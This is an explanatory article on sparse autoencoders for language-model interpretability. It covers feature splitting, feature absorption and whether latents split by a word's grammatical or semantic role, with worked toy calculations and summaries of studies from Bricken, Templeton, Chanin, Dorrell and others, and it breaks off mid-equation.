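# Feature splitting and role-dependent latents in sparse autoencoders

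## Sparse autoencoders, feature splitting and the question about roles

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a long learned list, its dictionary. Raw activations are columns of numbers, and researchers hope to attach meanings to the dictionary's items instead. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. Much current work goes back to *Towards Monosemanticity* by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), a report from the AI company Anthropic on a very small language model.

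Bricken and colleagues also described a complication called feature splitting. Where a small dictionary has one item for a concept, a larger dictionary for the same model often has several, each covering part of the cases. The parts may be subtopics, or they may depend on a word's role in its sentence, so that "actor" activates one item when the actor sees somebody and a different item when somebody sees the actor. Researchers disagree about why dictionaries split concepts and what a split reveals about the language model. The answer matters to anyone who uses a single item to detect a concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies and warned that an inactive item does not show that the information is absent.

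### Activations, features and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one vector for each token, called an activation vector, which is often several thousand numbers long. The vector for "chef" contains information about the word itself and about the tokens before it, which earlier layers have mixed in. The vector at a full stop can contain much of the information in the whole sentence.

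The linear representation hypothesis is a proposal about how to read such a vector. It holds that each property the model represents (each *feature*) has its own direction in the space of activations, and that the vector is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of whatever features are present. In symbols, with $x$ for the activation vector,

$$x \approx z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \cdots + z_M a_M .$$

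Each $a_i$ is a fixed direction, and the number $z_i$ gives the strength of feature $i$ in this text. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". A good representation of it should include features such as *is about tennis*, *mentions Djokovic*, *mentions Nadal* and *describes a decisive victory*. The weights for cats, algebraic geometry and nearly everything else should be zero. Features are sparse in the sense that any one text needs only a few of them, even though the total number may be enormous.

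This remains a hypothesis, as *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) stresses, and some results fit it poorly. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss experiments in which days of the week and months lie on circles in two-dimensional subspaces, so a single direction per concept seems to be the wrong description. Replacing the activations in those subspaces changed the model's answers, which shows that the model uses the circles. It is still disputed whether they are truly two-dimensional features, because several correlated one-dimensional features can also form a circle when they are represented in fewer dimensions than there are features.

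The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using the many *almost* perpendicular directions in high-dimensional spaces (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more than a few thousand properties. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even when a linear readout must be able to recover them. The drawback is interference, which means that reading off one feature also picks up a little of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it.

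Superposition would explain why individual neurons are so hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a unit is *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, while a *monosemantic* unit responds to one. (Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that two features can sit on perfectly perpendicular directions that happen to run diagonally to the neurons, and then each neuron responds to both features without any overlap between them.)

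### How the autoencoder works

If the two hypotheses hold, a method that looks for sparse sums of directions might find the features from the activations alone, without anyone supplying a list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder makes the attempt in two steps. Its encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into one number per dictionary item:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces any negative result by zero. The items are the *latents*, $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$, and the number of latents is the *width* of the dictionary, normally much larger than the length of $x$. The decoder then adds the pieces back together:

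$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

The vector $d_i$ is the latent's *decoder direction*, and $c$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts all the weights so as to lower the loss

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. The aim is to limit L0, the number of active latents, but L0 has no useful gradient for training, so the L1 penalty serves as a substitute. It is known to pull activations below their proper size even when the right latents are active. The autoencoder could also reduce the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to match. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each $d_i$ at one.

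The top-k rule enforces sparsity without the penalty by keeping only the $k$ largest activations on each input. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes two later variants. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, so one token may use more latents than another, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

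A sparse autoencoder's encoder uses only one matrix multiplication and one ReLU, and stronger algorithms for finding features exist. Bricken and colleagues preferred the simpler method partly because a stronger algorithm might find features in the activations that the language model itself cannot access, whereas a sparse autoencoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers. The method also scales. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

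A tiny case shows the arithmetic. Shi and colleagues consider three directions in a plane, each 120° from the others:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

Suppose the model uses these directions for *French text*, *mentions a dog* and *mentions tennis*, and an autoencoder has found all three. Let its encoder weights equal its decoder directions, with no offsets, and let $\lambda = 0.1$.

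- A French text with no dogs and no tennis, at strength 2, has the activation vector $(2, 0)$. Multiplying it with the three encoder directions gives 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is $(2, 0)$, which is exact. The loss is the penalty alone, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Three features share two dimensions here and nothing goes wrong.
- A French text that mentions a dog, with strengths 2 and 1, has the vector $(1.5,\ 0.87)$. The products are now 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the latents come out as 1.5, 0 and 0. The dog feature contributed +1 to its latent, the French feature contributed −1, and the two cancelled. The reconstruction is $(1.5, 0)$, with a squared error of 0.75 and a penalty of 0.15, for a loss of 0.90. Activations of 2, 1 and 0 would have reconstructed the vector perfectly at a loss of 0.30, but this encoder does not produce them.

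A top-k rule with $k = 1$ gives the same activations in both cases. If all three features are present at equal strength, their directions sum to the zero vector. An input with none of them also produces the zero vector, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. These problems are less severe in real activation spaces, because directions can overlap far less in thousands of dimensions than in a plane, and sparse features are rarely present together.

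### Latents, features and the base64 example

In the French text with the dog, the dog feature was present but the dog latent was at zero, so the two terms need separate definitions. A *feature* is a property that the language model itself represents. A *latent* is a unit of the autoencoder, which may or may not capture a feature. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues call the autoencoder's units "features", while Leask and colleagues and Shi and colleagues call them "latents" because researchers still have to establish that the units match features.

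The loss rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, so it doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder's latents match the model's true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which ones the autoencoders should find. The autoencoders recovered 9% of them. This figure comes from one synthetic set-up and is weak evidence about the rate in a real language model, where nobody has a list of the true features to check against.

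The distinction starts to matter when features split. The standard example comes from Bricken and colleagues, who trained dictionaries of many widths on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. It involves base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a couple of symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one that was active throughout base64 strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three that together covered the same strings. One responded mostly to letters within base64 and another mostly to digits. The third seemed arbitrary until the researchers noticed that it responded mostly to strings that decode into readable text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more latents for base64.

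At least for letters and digits, the split matched a real difference in which tokens come next. Both latents raised the probability of much the same next tokens, but the digit latent gave far less weight to further digits. This is because the tokenizer usually merges two adjacent digits into one token, so a digit that is its own token is unlikely to be followed by another. This is one hand-picked case in a very weak model, but it shows that a wide dictionary does not always split a concept at random.

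Bricken and colleagues saw latents merge as well as split between one dictionary width and the next, so larger dictionaries do not simply subdivide smaller ones. Narrower latents can also leave gaps in a general one. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) identified this effect as feature absorption, in which a seemingly general latent fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover.

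Related latents can differ in the position of the tokens they respond to, as well as in subject matter. The Arabic letter ث, for example, takes up two tokens in the small model. Bricken and colleagues found two latents for Arabic script, one that responded to the first token of such letters and another that responded to the last.

### Who sees whom

Take the sentences "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor". They contain the same words and describe different events. Suppose that an activation vector somewhere after the end of the sentence were a plain sum of one direction per word. Then both sentences would produce

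$$a_{\text{actor}} + a_{\text{see}} + a_{\text{chef}},$$

and the model could not tell them apart. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, make the point with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. The tennis headline has the same trouble: *mentions Djokovic*, *mentions Nadal* and *describes a decisive victory* leave open who won. Adding *has a subject* and *has an object* to the list would not help, because both sentences have both. The missing piece is the *binding*, the representation of which filler occupies which role. (A filler is the content and a role is the place it occupies. In the fraction 3/7, to borrow an example from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), the number 3 fills the role of numerator.)

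One solution is to give every pairing of word and role its own direction, with one for *actor as subject* and another for *actor as object*. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, study sentences of this form with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. At that scale the solution is practical, because the nouns need only 154 directions instead of 77. But they consider the number needed for every word and syntactic position in English far too large. They favour tensor product representations, which build each pairing from a reusable vector for the word and a reusable vector for the role.

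Capable language models distinguish the two sentences somehow, but it is uncertain how the difference shows up in a dictionary. A *role-neutral* latent for "actor" would respond in both sentences. With a pair of *role-specific* latents, one would respond to the actor who sees and the other to the actor whom the chef sees. This would look just like the base64 split, with roles in place of letters and digits. A role-neutral latent would not show that the model had lost the information about who sees whom, since that information could be in other latents or in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

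"Role" itself has at least three meanings here, and the two sentences do not separate them.

*Grammatical role* is a word's syntactic function. In "the actor will see the chef", "actor" is the subject and "chef" is the object. *Semantic role* is the part someone or something plays in an event. The agent does something, and the patient has it done to them. (Linguists often class someone who merely sees as an experiencer, but "agent" is used loosely here.) In both this sentence and its reverse, "the chef will see the actor", the subject is also the agent and comes first. A latent that responds to "actor" in only one of them might therefore be tracking syntax, meaning or word order. The passive separates meaning from the other two. In "the chef will be seen by the actor", "chef" is the subject and comes first, but the actor is still the agent.

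*Functional role* is whether the model is reading the word in the input or preparing to produce it. Zhang and McCoy use prompts similar to "the actor will see the chef. the chef will be seen by the", where the next word should be "actor". A latent that activates on the final "the" and makes "actor" more probable relates to the upcoming word, whatever its label. Bricken and colleagues noticed that every latent they found in their one-layer model could be interpreted either as responding to the input or as predicting the output. For instance, the latent most active on "the" in mathematical prose also promoted nouns such as "denominator". In a deeper model, there is less reason to expect the two interpretations to agree, because many layers separate a latent from the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore describe what activates a latent separately from what it contributes to the output.

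There are four main views of what a split by role would mean. The post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* argues that the L1 penalty may push latents towards common combinations of features, which would make a latent for *actor as subject* a by-product of training. Peng and colleagues hold that wider dictionaries, trained at a suitable sparsity, recover more of the model's real features, both general and specific. Leask and colleagues argue that no single width gives the correct dictionary, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task. Wattenberg and Viégas raise the possibility that role-specific latents are traces of binding, with the model using a different direction for the same concept in each role.

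## The view that splitting is a by-product of the sparsity penalty

Demian Till set out this view in the post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* in February 2024, a few months after Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting. The training loss penalizes latent activation, and using one latent for a frequent combination of features incurs a smaller penalty than using two latents for its parts. The argument does not depend on how the language model uses the combination. If it is right, a wide enough dictionary will contain a latent for *actor as subject* even when the model has only separate features for "actor" and "subject".

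### Common combinations and rare features

Till's example has three features and a dictionary with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. A researcher would want one latent per feature. Training may instead produce a latent for feature 1 alone, a latent for feature 2 alone and a latent for both together, with nothing left for feature 3. (The encoder needs negative weights that silence the first two latents when both features are present. Otherwise all three would be active at once and there would be no saving.)

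A simple example shows when this lowers the total loss. Let the three directions be perpendicular, let every feature have strength 1, and let $\lambda = 0.1$. When features 1 and 2 occur together, separate latents incur a penalty of 0.2. The combined latent has a direction halfway between the two and an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so its penalty is 0.14, a saving of about 0.06. When feature 3 occurs and has no latent, the reconstruction error is 1, whereas representing it would incur a penalty of 0.1, so leaving it out adds 0.9 to the loss each time. The combined latent therefore displaces feature 3 once features 1 and 2 occur together more than about 15 times as often as feature 3 occurs. Frequencies in real text surely differ by much larger factors.

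Widening the dictionary to include a fourth latent would leave room for feature 3 if features 1 and 2 always occurred in the same proportion. If their proportion varies, Till points out, the dictionary may use the extra latent for a second mixture of the two and still miss feature 3. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the incentive to combine features, but it also gives up the sparsity that was supposed to make latents interpretable. Till doubts that any value of $\lambda$ avoids both problems, because Bricken and colleagues tried a range of values and found splitting at all of them.

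In one example from Bricken and colleagues, a dictionary with 512 latents had one for "the" in mathematical prose, while a dictionary with 16,384 had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the model has many very similar features, which a narrow dictionary can only summarise. Till suggests instead that the model has a few nearly perpendicular features (the token "the", mathematical prose, topology, abstract algebra), and that a wider dictionary has room for latents that represent rarer combinations of them.

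Both explanations predict the clusters of similar decoder directions that Bricken and colleagues saw, so the clusters are not evidence for one over the other. In Till's account, a latent for "the" in mathematics and a latent for "the" in physics share one of their two components, so their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 even if all the underlying features are perpendicular.

Till proposed a test that adds a penalty for overlap between decoder directions. If the model's own features overlap heavily, reconstruction should get much worse. A commenter on the post tried this with 8,192 latents on a one-layer model, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about one more latent active per input. That fits Till's account, but it was one quick run, and a dictionary can reconstruct well without finding the right directions.

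### Deriving absorption

The argument is at its simplest when one feature never occurs without another. Every occurrence of the word "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. Let $a_1$ be the direction for *starts with S* and $a_2$ the direction for *the word "short"*, both of length one and perpendicular. There are three kinds of input:

- neither feature is present, and the activation vector is zero
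- only feature 1 is present, with probability $p_{10}$, and the vector is $a_1$
- both are present, with probability $p_{11}$, and the vector is $a_1 + a_2$.

A dictionary with separate latents has the decoder directions $a_1$ and $a_2$. On the word "short", each latent has activation 1, so L1 and L0 are both 2.

Now replace the second decoder direction with $(a_1 + a_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and let the encoder weights be $a_1 - a_2$ for the first latent and $\sqrt{2}\,a_2$ for the second. On another S-word the activations are 1 and 0, as before. On "short" the first latent gets $1 - 1 = 0$ and the second gets $\sqrt{2}$. The reconstruction is

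$$\sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt{2}} = a_1 + a_2,$$

which is exact. L1 has fallen from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$ and L0 from 2 to 1. Averaged over all inputs, L1 falls by $(2 - \sqrt{2})\,p_{11} \approx 0.59\,p_{11}$, the loss falls by $\lambda$ times that amount, and L0 falls by $p_{11}$. The first latent still looks like a detector for S-words, but it is now silent on "short". This is absorption.

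Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result with a parameter $\delta$ that runs from 0 (separate latents) to 1 (full absorption). Their second decoder direction is $a_2 + \delta a_1$, and they do not fix its length, so L1 on the joint input is $2 - \delta$ and drops all the way to 1. Part of that drop comes from the longer decoder vector. With the length fixed at one, L1 on the joint input becomes

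$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which also falls steadily, from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$. Either way there is a continuous downhill path from the separate latents to full absorption, and reconstruction is perfect at every point on it. The proof covers only dictionaries on this path, so it doesn't show that training must end there.

Absorption also needs no extra width, since both dictionaries have two latents.

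### The same sum for roles

Nouns and roles are not nested in this way. An actor can be a subject or an object, and a subject can be any noun. *Tree SAE* (2026) calls the general case "feature composition" and gives the example of a single latent for "red triangle" that replaces one for "red" and one for "triangle", with the same reconstruction and a lower L0.

The model might represent the token "actor" in "the actor will see the chef" as the sum of a feature for the noun and a feature for the role. If so, with the 77 occupations in Zhang and McCoy's sentences and two roles, a dictionary of 79 latents can represent every noun token with two latents active. A dictionary of 154 latents, one for each pairing of occupation and role, can do it with one. As in the previous section, L1 falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$ and L0 from 2 to 1, but here the reduction requires 75 more latents.

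The by-product view predicts that latents will be role-neutral in narrow dictionaries and role-specific in wide ones. Frequent nouns should split first, because a latent for a noun in a particular role reduces the loss in proportion to how often the noun appears in that role.

The calculation assumes that noun and role always have the same relative strength. If the noun has strength 1 and the role has strength $t$, a latent that combines them in equal parts leaves a squared error of $(1-t)^2/2$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, this error exceeds the reduction in the sparsity penalty when $t$ is below about 0.7 or above about 1.4. If relative strengths vary more than that in a real model, the autoencoder would need either more role-specific latents for other proportions or a role-neutral latent that is weakly active alongside the existing ones to correct the error.

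The argument also depends on which token is examined. At the full stop, a plain sum of features would be the same for "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor", so a latent that distinguishes the two sentences there must draw on some information already in the activation about which noun has which role. At the noun's own token, a latent for *actor as subject* would appear whether the model had a dedicated direction for the pairing or added separate directions for *actor* and *subject*, so finding the latent there does not show which the model does.

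### First letters in trained dictionaries

Chanin and colleagues first used artificial data to test whether training produces the dictionaries that these calculations favour. They placed four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space and trained an autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped activating when both were present, and the decoder direction for feature 1 became a mixture of the two features' directions. The other two latents were unaffected.

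Chanin and colleagues also relaxed the assumptions. With some random variation in the general feature's strength, its latent stayed weakly active on inputs with both features, at 0.22 instead of 1.00 in one example, and was inactive when the general feature was weak. When the specific feature occurred on its own 5% of the time, the general latent's activation on inputs with both features was 0.67. They call this partial absorption. It matters for roles because a noun occurs with a given role much less consistently than "short" occurs with the letter S.

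Their main experiment used Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google with about two billion parameters. The prompts listed words with their first letters and then asked for the first letter of a new word, which the model usually gets right. The researchers compared two ways of reading the letter at the new word's token. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier that they trained on the raw activations with the correct answers. The other was the single latent that best matched the probe in Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, which Google DeepMind has published for this model.

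No dictionary did as well as the probe. The sparser ones tended to have first-letter latents that were rarely wrong when active but missed many words, while latents in the less sparse ones missed fewer words but were wrong more often.

In a layer 3 dictionary, one latent is active on most tokens that begin with S but misses "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. The "short" latent's direction is only weakly aligned with the S-probe (a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's), but its activation on "short" is about five times as large as the main latent's usual activation, so it adds about as much of the S-direction to the reconstruction. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the answer S, but had hardly any effect when the researchers first removed the S-component from the latent's direction.

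This is good evidence that the gap is in the dictionary, not the model. On "short", the probe finds the general feature and the model uses it to answer, but the general latent is missing.

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues counted words that the probe classified correctly while every first-letter latent was inactive and one other latent clearly encoded the letter. The rate of such cases was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. Every dictionary they tested showed some absorption, including those they trained on the smaller models Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The true rates are probably higher, because the count leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents jointly encode the letter. The count also stops at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by layer 18 the model has moved the letter information to the token where it will answer.

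Some splits in the study were not absorption. For example, one dictionary had separate latents for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". Chanin and colleagues consider such a split harmless because the two latents are easy to find and together detect what one general latent would. These splits also became more frequent with greater sparsity. Spelling is a convenient test because the hierarchy is exact and the right answers are known, but the experiment did not include roles, so a separate test is needed to see whether nouns and roles behave the same way.

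### A thousand random latents against two

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) noticed that their dictionaries for GPT-2 Small spread a two-valued attribute over many latents. They wanted to know whether the loss alone could cause this, so they looked at a case with no hierarchy and no combinations.

Makelov and colleagues used artificial data consisting of two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ has length 2. An observer who knew the centres could assign over 95% of the points to the right cluster. The natural dictionary has one latent for each cluster, and a two-latent autoencoder finds roughly that solution when $\lambda$ is between 1 and 3. They searched for the best loss achievable by a dictionary of this form at each value of $\lambda$.

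They compared the two-latent dictionary with an untrained dictionary of 1,000 latents. They drew its encoder weights at random from a scaled-down copy of the data distribution, normalized the same vectors to unit length for the decoder directions, and gave all latents the same offset. For each penalty weight $\lambda$, they tuned only the overall scale of the encoder. The random dictionary had a lower total loss at every $\lambda$ up to about 7. Above that, the two-latent dictionary has latents active on fewer than 2% of the points. More data would not change the result, because the construction does not depend on a training sample. Wide dictionaries that they trained on the same data also ended up with many active latents.

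So a dictionary can split a two-way distinction into many latents even when the data contain no finer categories. It's less clear how far this carries over to language models. The random scatter around each centre has an average squared length of 100, while $\mu$ has a squared length of 4. Two latents along $\mu$ and $-\mu$ can therefore account for at most about 5% of the total squared length, and the wide dictionary does better by reconstructing some of the scatter. The scatter is dense and contains no sparse features, so these data violate the assumption behind sparse autoencoders. The toy model is a good guide to real activations only to the extent that they contain a similar dense component. Makelov and colleagues note that over-splitting doesn't necessarily mean an autoencoder has failed, because a two-valued attribute may not belong to the sparsest description of the activations.

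### What an optimal dictionary looks like

The results so far compare particular dictionaries. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, asks what must hold for any dictionary that minimises the L1 loss, if the activations can take whatever non-negative values are best and no encoder limits them. One of the resulting conditions concerns pairs of latents. Take latents 1 and 2, let $\theta$ be the angle between their decoder directions, and rescale the activation of latent 2 to

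$$g_2 = \frac{f_2}{\text{mean of } f_2} - 1,$$

which is $-1$ whenever the latent is silent. Then $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and the largest value that $g_2$ takes *while latent 1 is silent*.

Suppose latent 1 stands for "dog" and latent 2 for "labrador". Whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is inactive too, so $g_2$ is always $-1$. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which means the two latents would need identical directions. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a general latent together with a specific one that is active only when the general one is. It can split "dog" into breeds, or keep "labrador" and narrow the general latent to other dogs. Dorrell points out that absorption is then a form of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others".

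Nouns and roles pass this test. The latent for "actor" is still active in some sentences where the latent for *subject* is inactive, so the range of $g_2$ is wide enough for any angle. A dictionary of 79 latents for nouns and roles isn't unstable in the way that the latents for "dog" and "labrador" are.

A dictionary with separate latents for the actor and its role is still not the best one if more latents are available. When an input activates two latents, a single new latent pointing in the input's direction can reconstruct it equally well with less total activation. Dorrell shows that, with unlimited width, one optimal dictionary has a latent for every data point, or for every group of points on the same ray from the constant offset. Extra latents stop helping once no input has a reconstruction error larger than $\lambda/2$. For the actor in subject position, separate latents leave an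 error of about $0.71\lambda$, because the penalty shrinks each of the two activations by $\lambda/2$. One combined latent reduces the error to $\lambda/2$. With unlimited width, the L1 loss therefore favours role-specific latents, just as it favours combined latents for other features that occur together.

Dorrell also tested the condition on a dictionary for GPT-2 Small. No pair among 3,700 latents broke it on the kind of text used for training. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, often because one latent was active only when another was. This shows that pairs can break the condition, and that the dictionary lacks nested pairs only on data like its training data. But no pairs would break the condition on that data if the model had no hierarchical features to begin with, so the result doesn't show by itself that training removed them.

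### L1 and top-k training

Many recent dictionaries don't use an L1 penalty, so it matters which of these results hold without it. The fall from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$ is specific to L1 with decoder directions of length one, and it depends on the angle $\theta$ between the two features. The combined latent has an activation of $\sqrt{2 + 2\cos\theta}$, so L1 falls only from 2 to 1.73 for features 60° apart, and barely falls for features in nearly the same direction. L0 falls from 2 to 1 at any angle.

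The top-k rule has no sparsity penalty to reduce, so the advantage of a combined latent is better reconstruction. With $k = 1$, a dictionary with separate latents for "actor" and *subject* has to omit one of them, which gives a squared error of 1, while a latent for the combination gives no error. With $k = 2$ and nothing else in the input, both dictionaries are exact and combining gains nothing. Real activations probably contain far more than $k$ features, in which case each combination frees one of the $k$ active latents to represent something else. *C2R* (2026) proves for a pair of latents that L1 and top-k constraints both favour splitting and absorption over separate latents when reconstruction is equally good.

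Absorption also appears in experiments without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a BatchTopK dictionary with $k = 2$, which they trained on 12 artificial features, one of which occurred only together with another. They also found it in the top-k dictionaries they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and in the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which use JumpReLU. By contrast, the pairwise condition and the wide limit in Dorrell's work, and the comparison by Makelov and colleagues, are results about L1.

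### Optimal and trained dictionaries

A trained dictionary may not match the theoretical optimum. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained L1 autoencoders on 256 artificial features in 64 dimensions, in which some features occurred only together with a "parent" feature. For a parent and one dependent feature, with ideal activations, the theoretical optimum has one latent for the parent and one for the normalised sum of the two, as in the derivation above. Yet in 200 training runs no latent met the criterion for a merged pair, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair, and no run recovered all the true features. Another 3,300 runs with a more common optimisation method gave the same result.

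These dictionaries learned something else. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but typical features had no closely matching latent, and 10 to 28 times as many latents were active as the data required. In the settings without nesting, about eight features were present at once in only 64 dimensions, which is much more crowded than the artificial data of Chanin and colleagues. An autoencoder that cannot find the individual features is a poor test of whether it would merge them, so these runs do not contradict the absorption in Gemma-2-2B. They do mean that the dictionaries Chanin and colleagues trained support the by-product view more strongly than any proof about the optimum does. Plascencia leaves open whether the gap between theory and training comes from the simple encoder, the larger number of features, the finite sample or the path that optimisation takes.

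## The view that larger dictionaries recover the model's own features

Bricken and colleagues attributed splitting mainly to the language model, which they believed has many very similar features. They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited width would recover an idealised set of these features, many of them in tight clusters with similar directions, while a narrow dictionary has to cover each cluster with a single, less precise latent. On this view, a latent for *actor as subject* could correspond to one of the model's own features.

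In October 2026 Peng and colleagues published a revised version of this view, with theorems and tests. The main change is that they expect a wide enough dictionary to contain both general and specific latents, whereas Bricken and colleagues regarded general latents as summaries of finer features.

### A hundred latents for "the"

One of the larger dictionaries Bricken and colleagues trained had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text. Others responded to "a", "of" or full stops in particular contexts. This surprised them, because a model could represent "the" and physics as separate features (a compositional code) and would not need a feature for "the" in physics (a local code). They granted that the L1 penalty might produce local codes in the dictionary even when the model's code is compositional, a possibility Till later developed. But they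 expected the model's own code to be partly local, because a local code allows sharper predictions.

In a one-layer model, each active feature adds something to the score of every possible next token. If "the" and physics are separate features, their joint contribution to the score of a token $w$ is

$$s(w) = s_{\text{the}}(w) + s_{\text{physics}}(w).$$

If "Lagrangian" follows "the" in physics texts more often than the sum of the separate effects of "the" and physics implies, then to predict the word well, the model needs a feature for the combination. The latents' effects on the output seem consistent with this. The latent for "the" in machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and the one for "the" in gravitation and field theory promoted "gauge" and "Lagrangian". But adding the separate effects would also promote topical nouns, so settling the matter would take evidence that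 the boost is larger than their sum. The argument is also weaker for deeper models, where later layers can compute the combination from separate features.

The conjecture explains why the directions in a cluster are similar. Nearly every full stop is followed by a space and a capital letter, so features for full stops in different contexts should have similar effects and therefore similar directions. The conjecture also explains why the narrowest dictionaries had latents that were active on every instance of a single token, such as a word-initial "P". Wider dictionaries had several "P" latents for different contexts, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that the single latent was a merged cluster. This may not be true of every single-token latent. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examined 3.5 million latents from five models and found that single-token latents were concentrated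 in layer 0, where a model has had little chance to add information from the context.

Two controls suggest that the latents reflect something the model has learned. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained a new dictionary, the dictionary had many single-token latents, but the researchers could make little sense of the others. They also trained a second model from a different random start. The typical latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the second model's dictionary, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This correlation is weaker evidence against the by-product view than it looks, because both models learned from the same text, so the same combinations were common for both.

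Bricken and colleagues were not sure that a model has a definite number of features. If some features form continuous families, splitting could go on indefinitely.

### Latents for chemical elements

Templeton and colleagues studied which concepts have their own latent in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short prompt that named a concept, such as a chemical element, and took the five most active latents on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept.

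The dictionaries almost always had a latent for chemical elements that the training text mentions often, but lacked latents for those it rarely mentions. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer elements, and the same was true of cities, animals and foods. A dictionary was more likely than not to have a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency reached roughly one over the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so a concept needed about one mention in 12 million tokens to reach this threshold. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

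Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model can list all of them. Templeton and colleagues took this as a sign that the model has many more features than they had found. They also noted that several general latents can together specify a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, *large non-capital city* and *in New York state* together specify New York City.

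Some of the latents in the larger dictionaries came from splitting. One "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. But the two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart nearby in the smallest, so extra width adds new content as well as subdividing the old. The dependence on frequency does not favour either explanation, because the by-product view also predicts that common combinations get latents first.

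### Atoms and when they are unique

Peng and colleagues start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. They postulate that the weighted sum of feature directions, $x = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i a_i$, is *exact* for every text. The $M$ directions have length one, no strength $z_i$ is negative, and at most $K$ strengths are above zero for any text. These are the atomic features, or atoms. It must also be possible to read the strengths back from $x$. To guarantee this, Peng and colleagues require a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that

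$$\|Av\| \ge \gamma \|v\|$$

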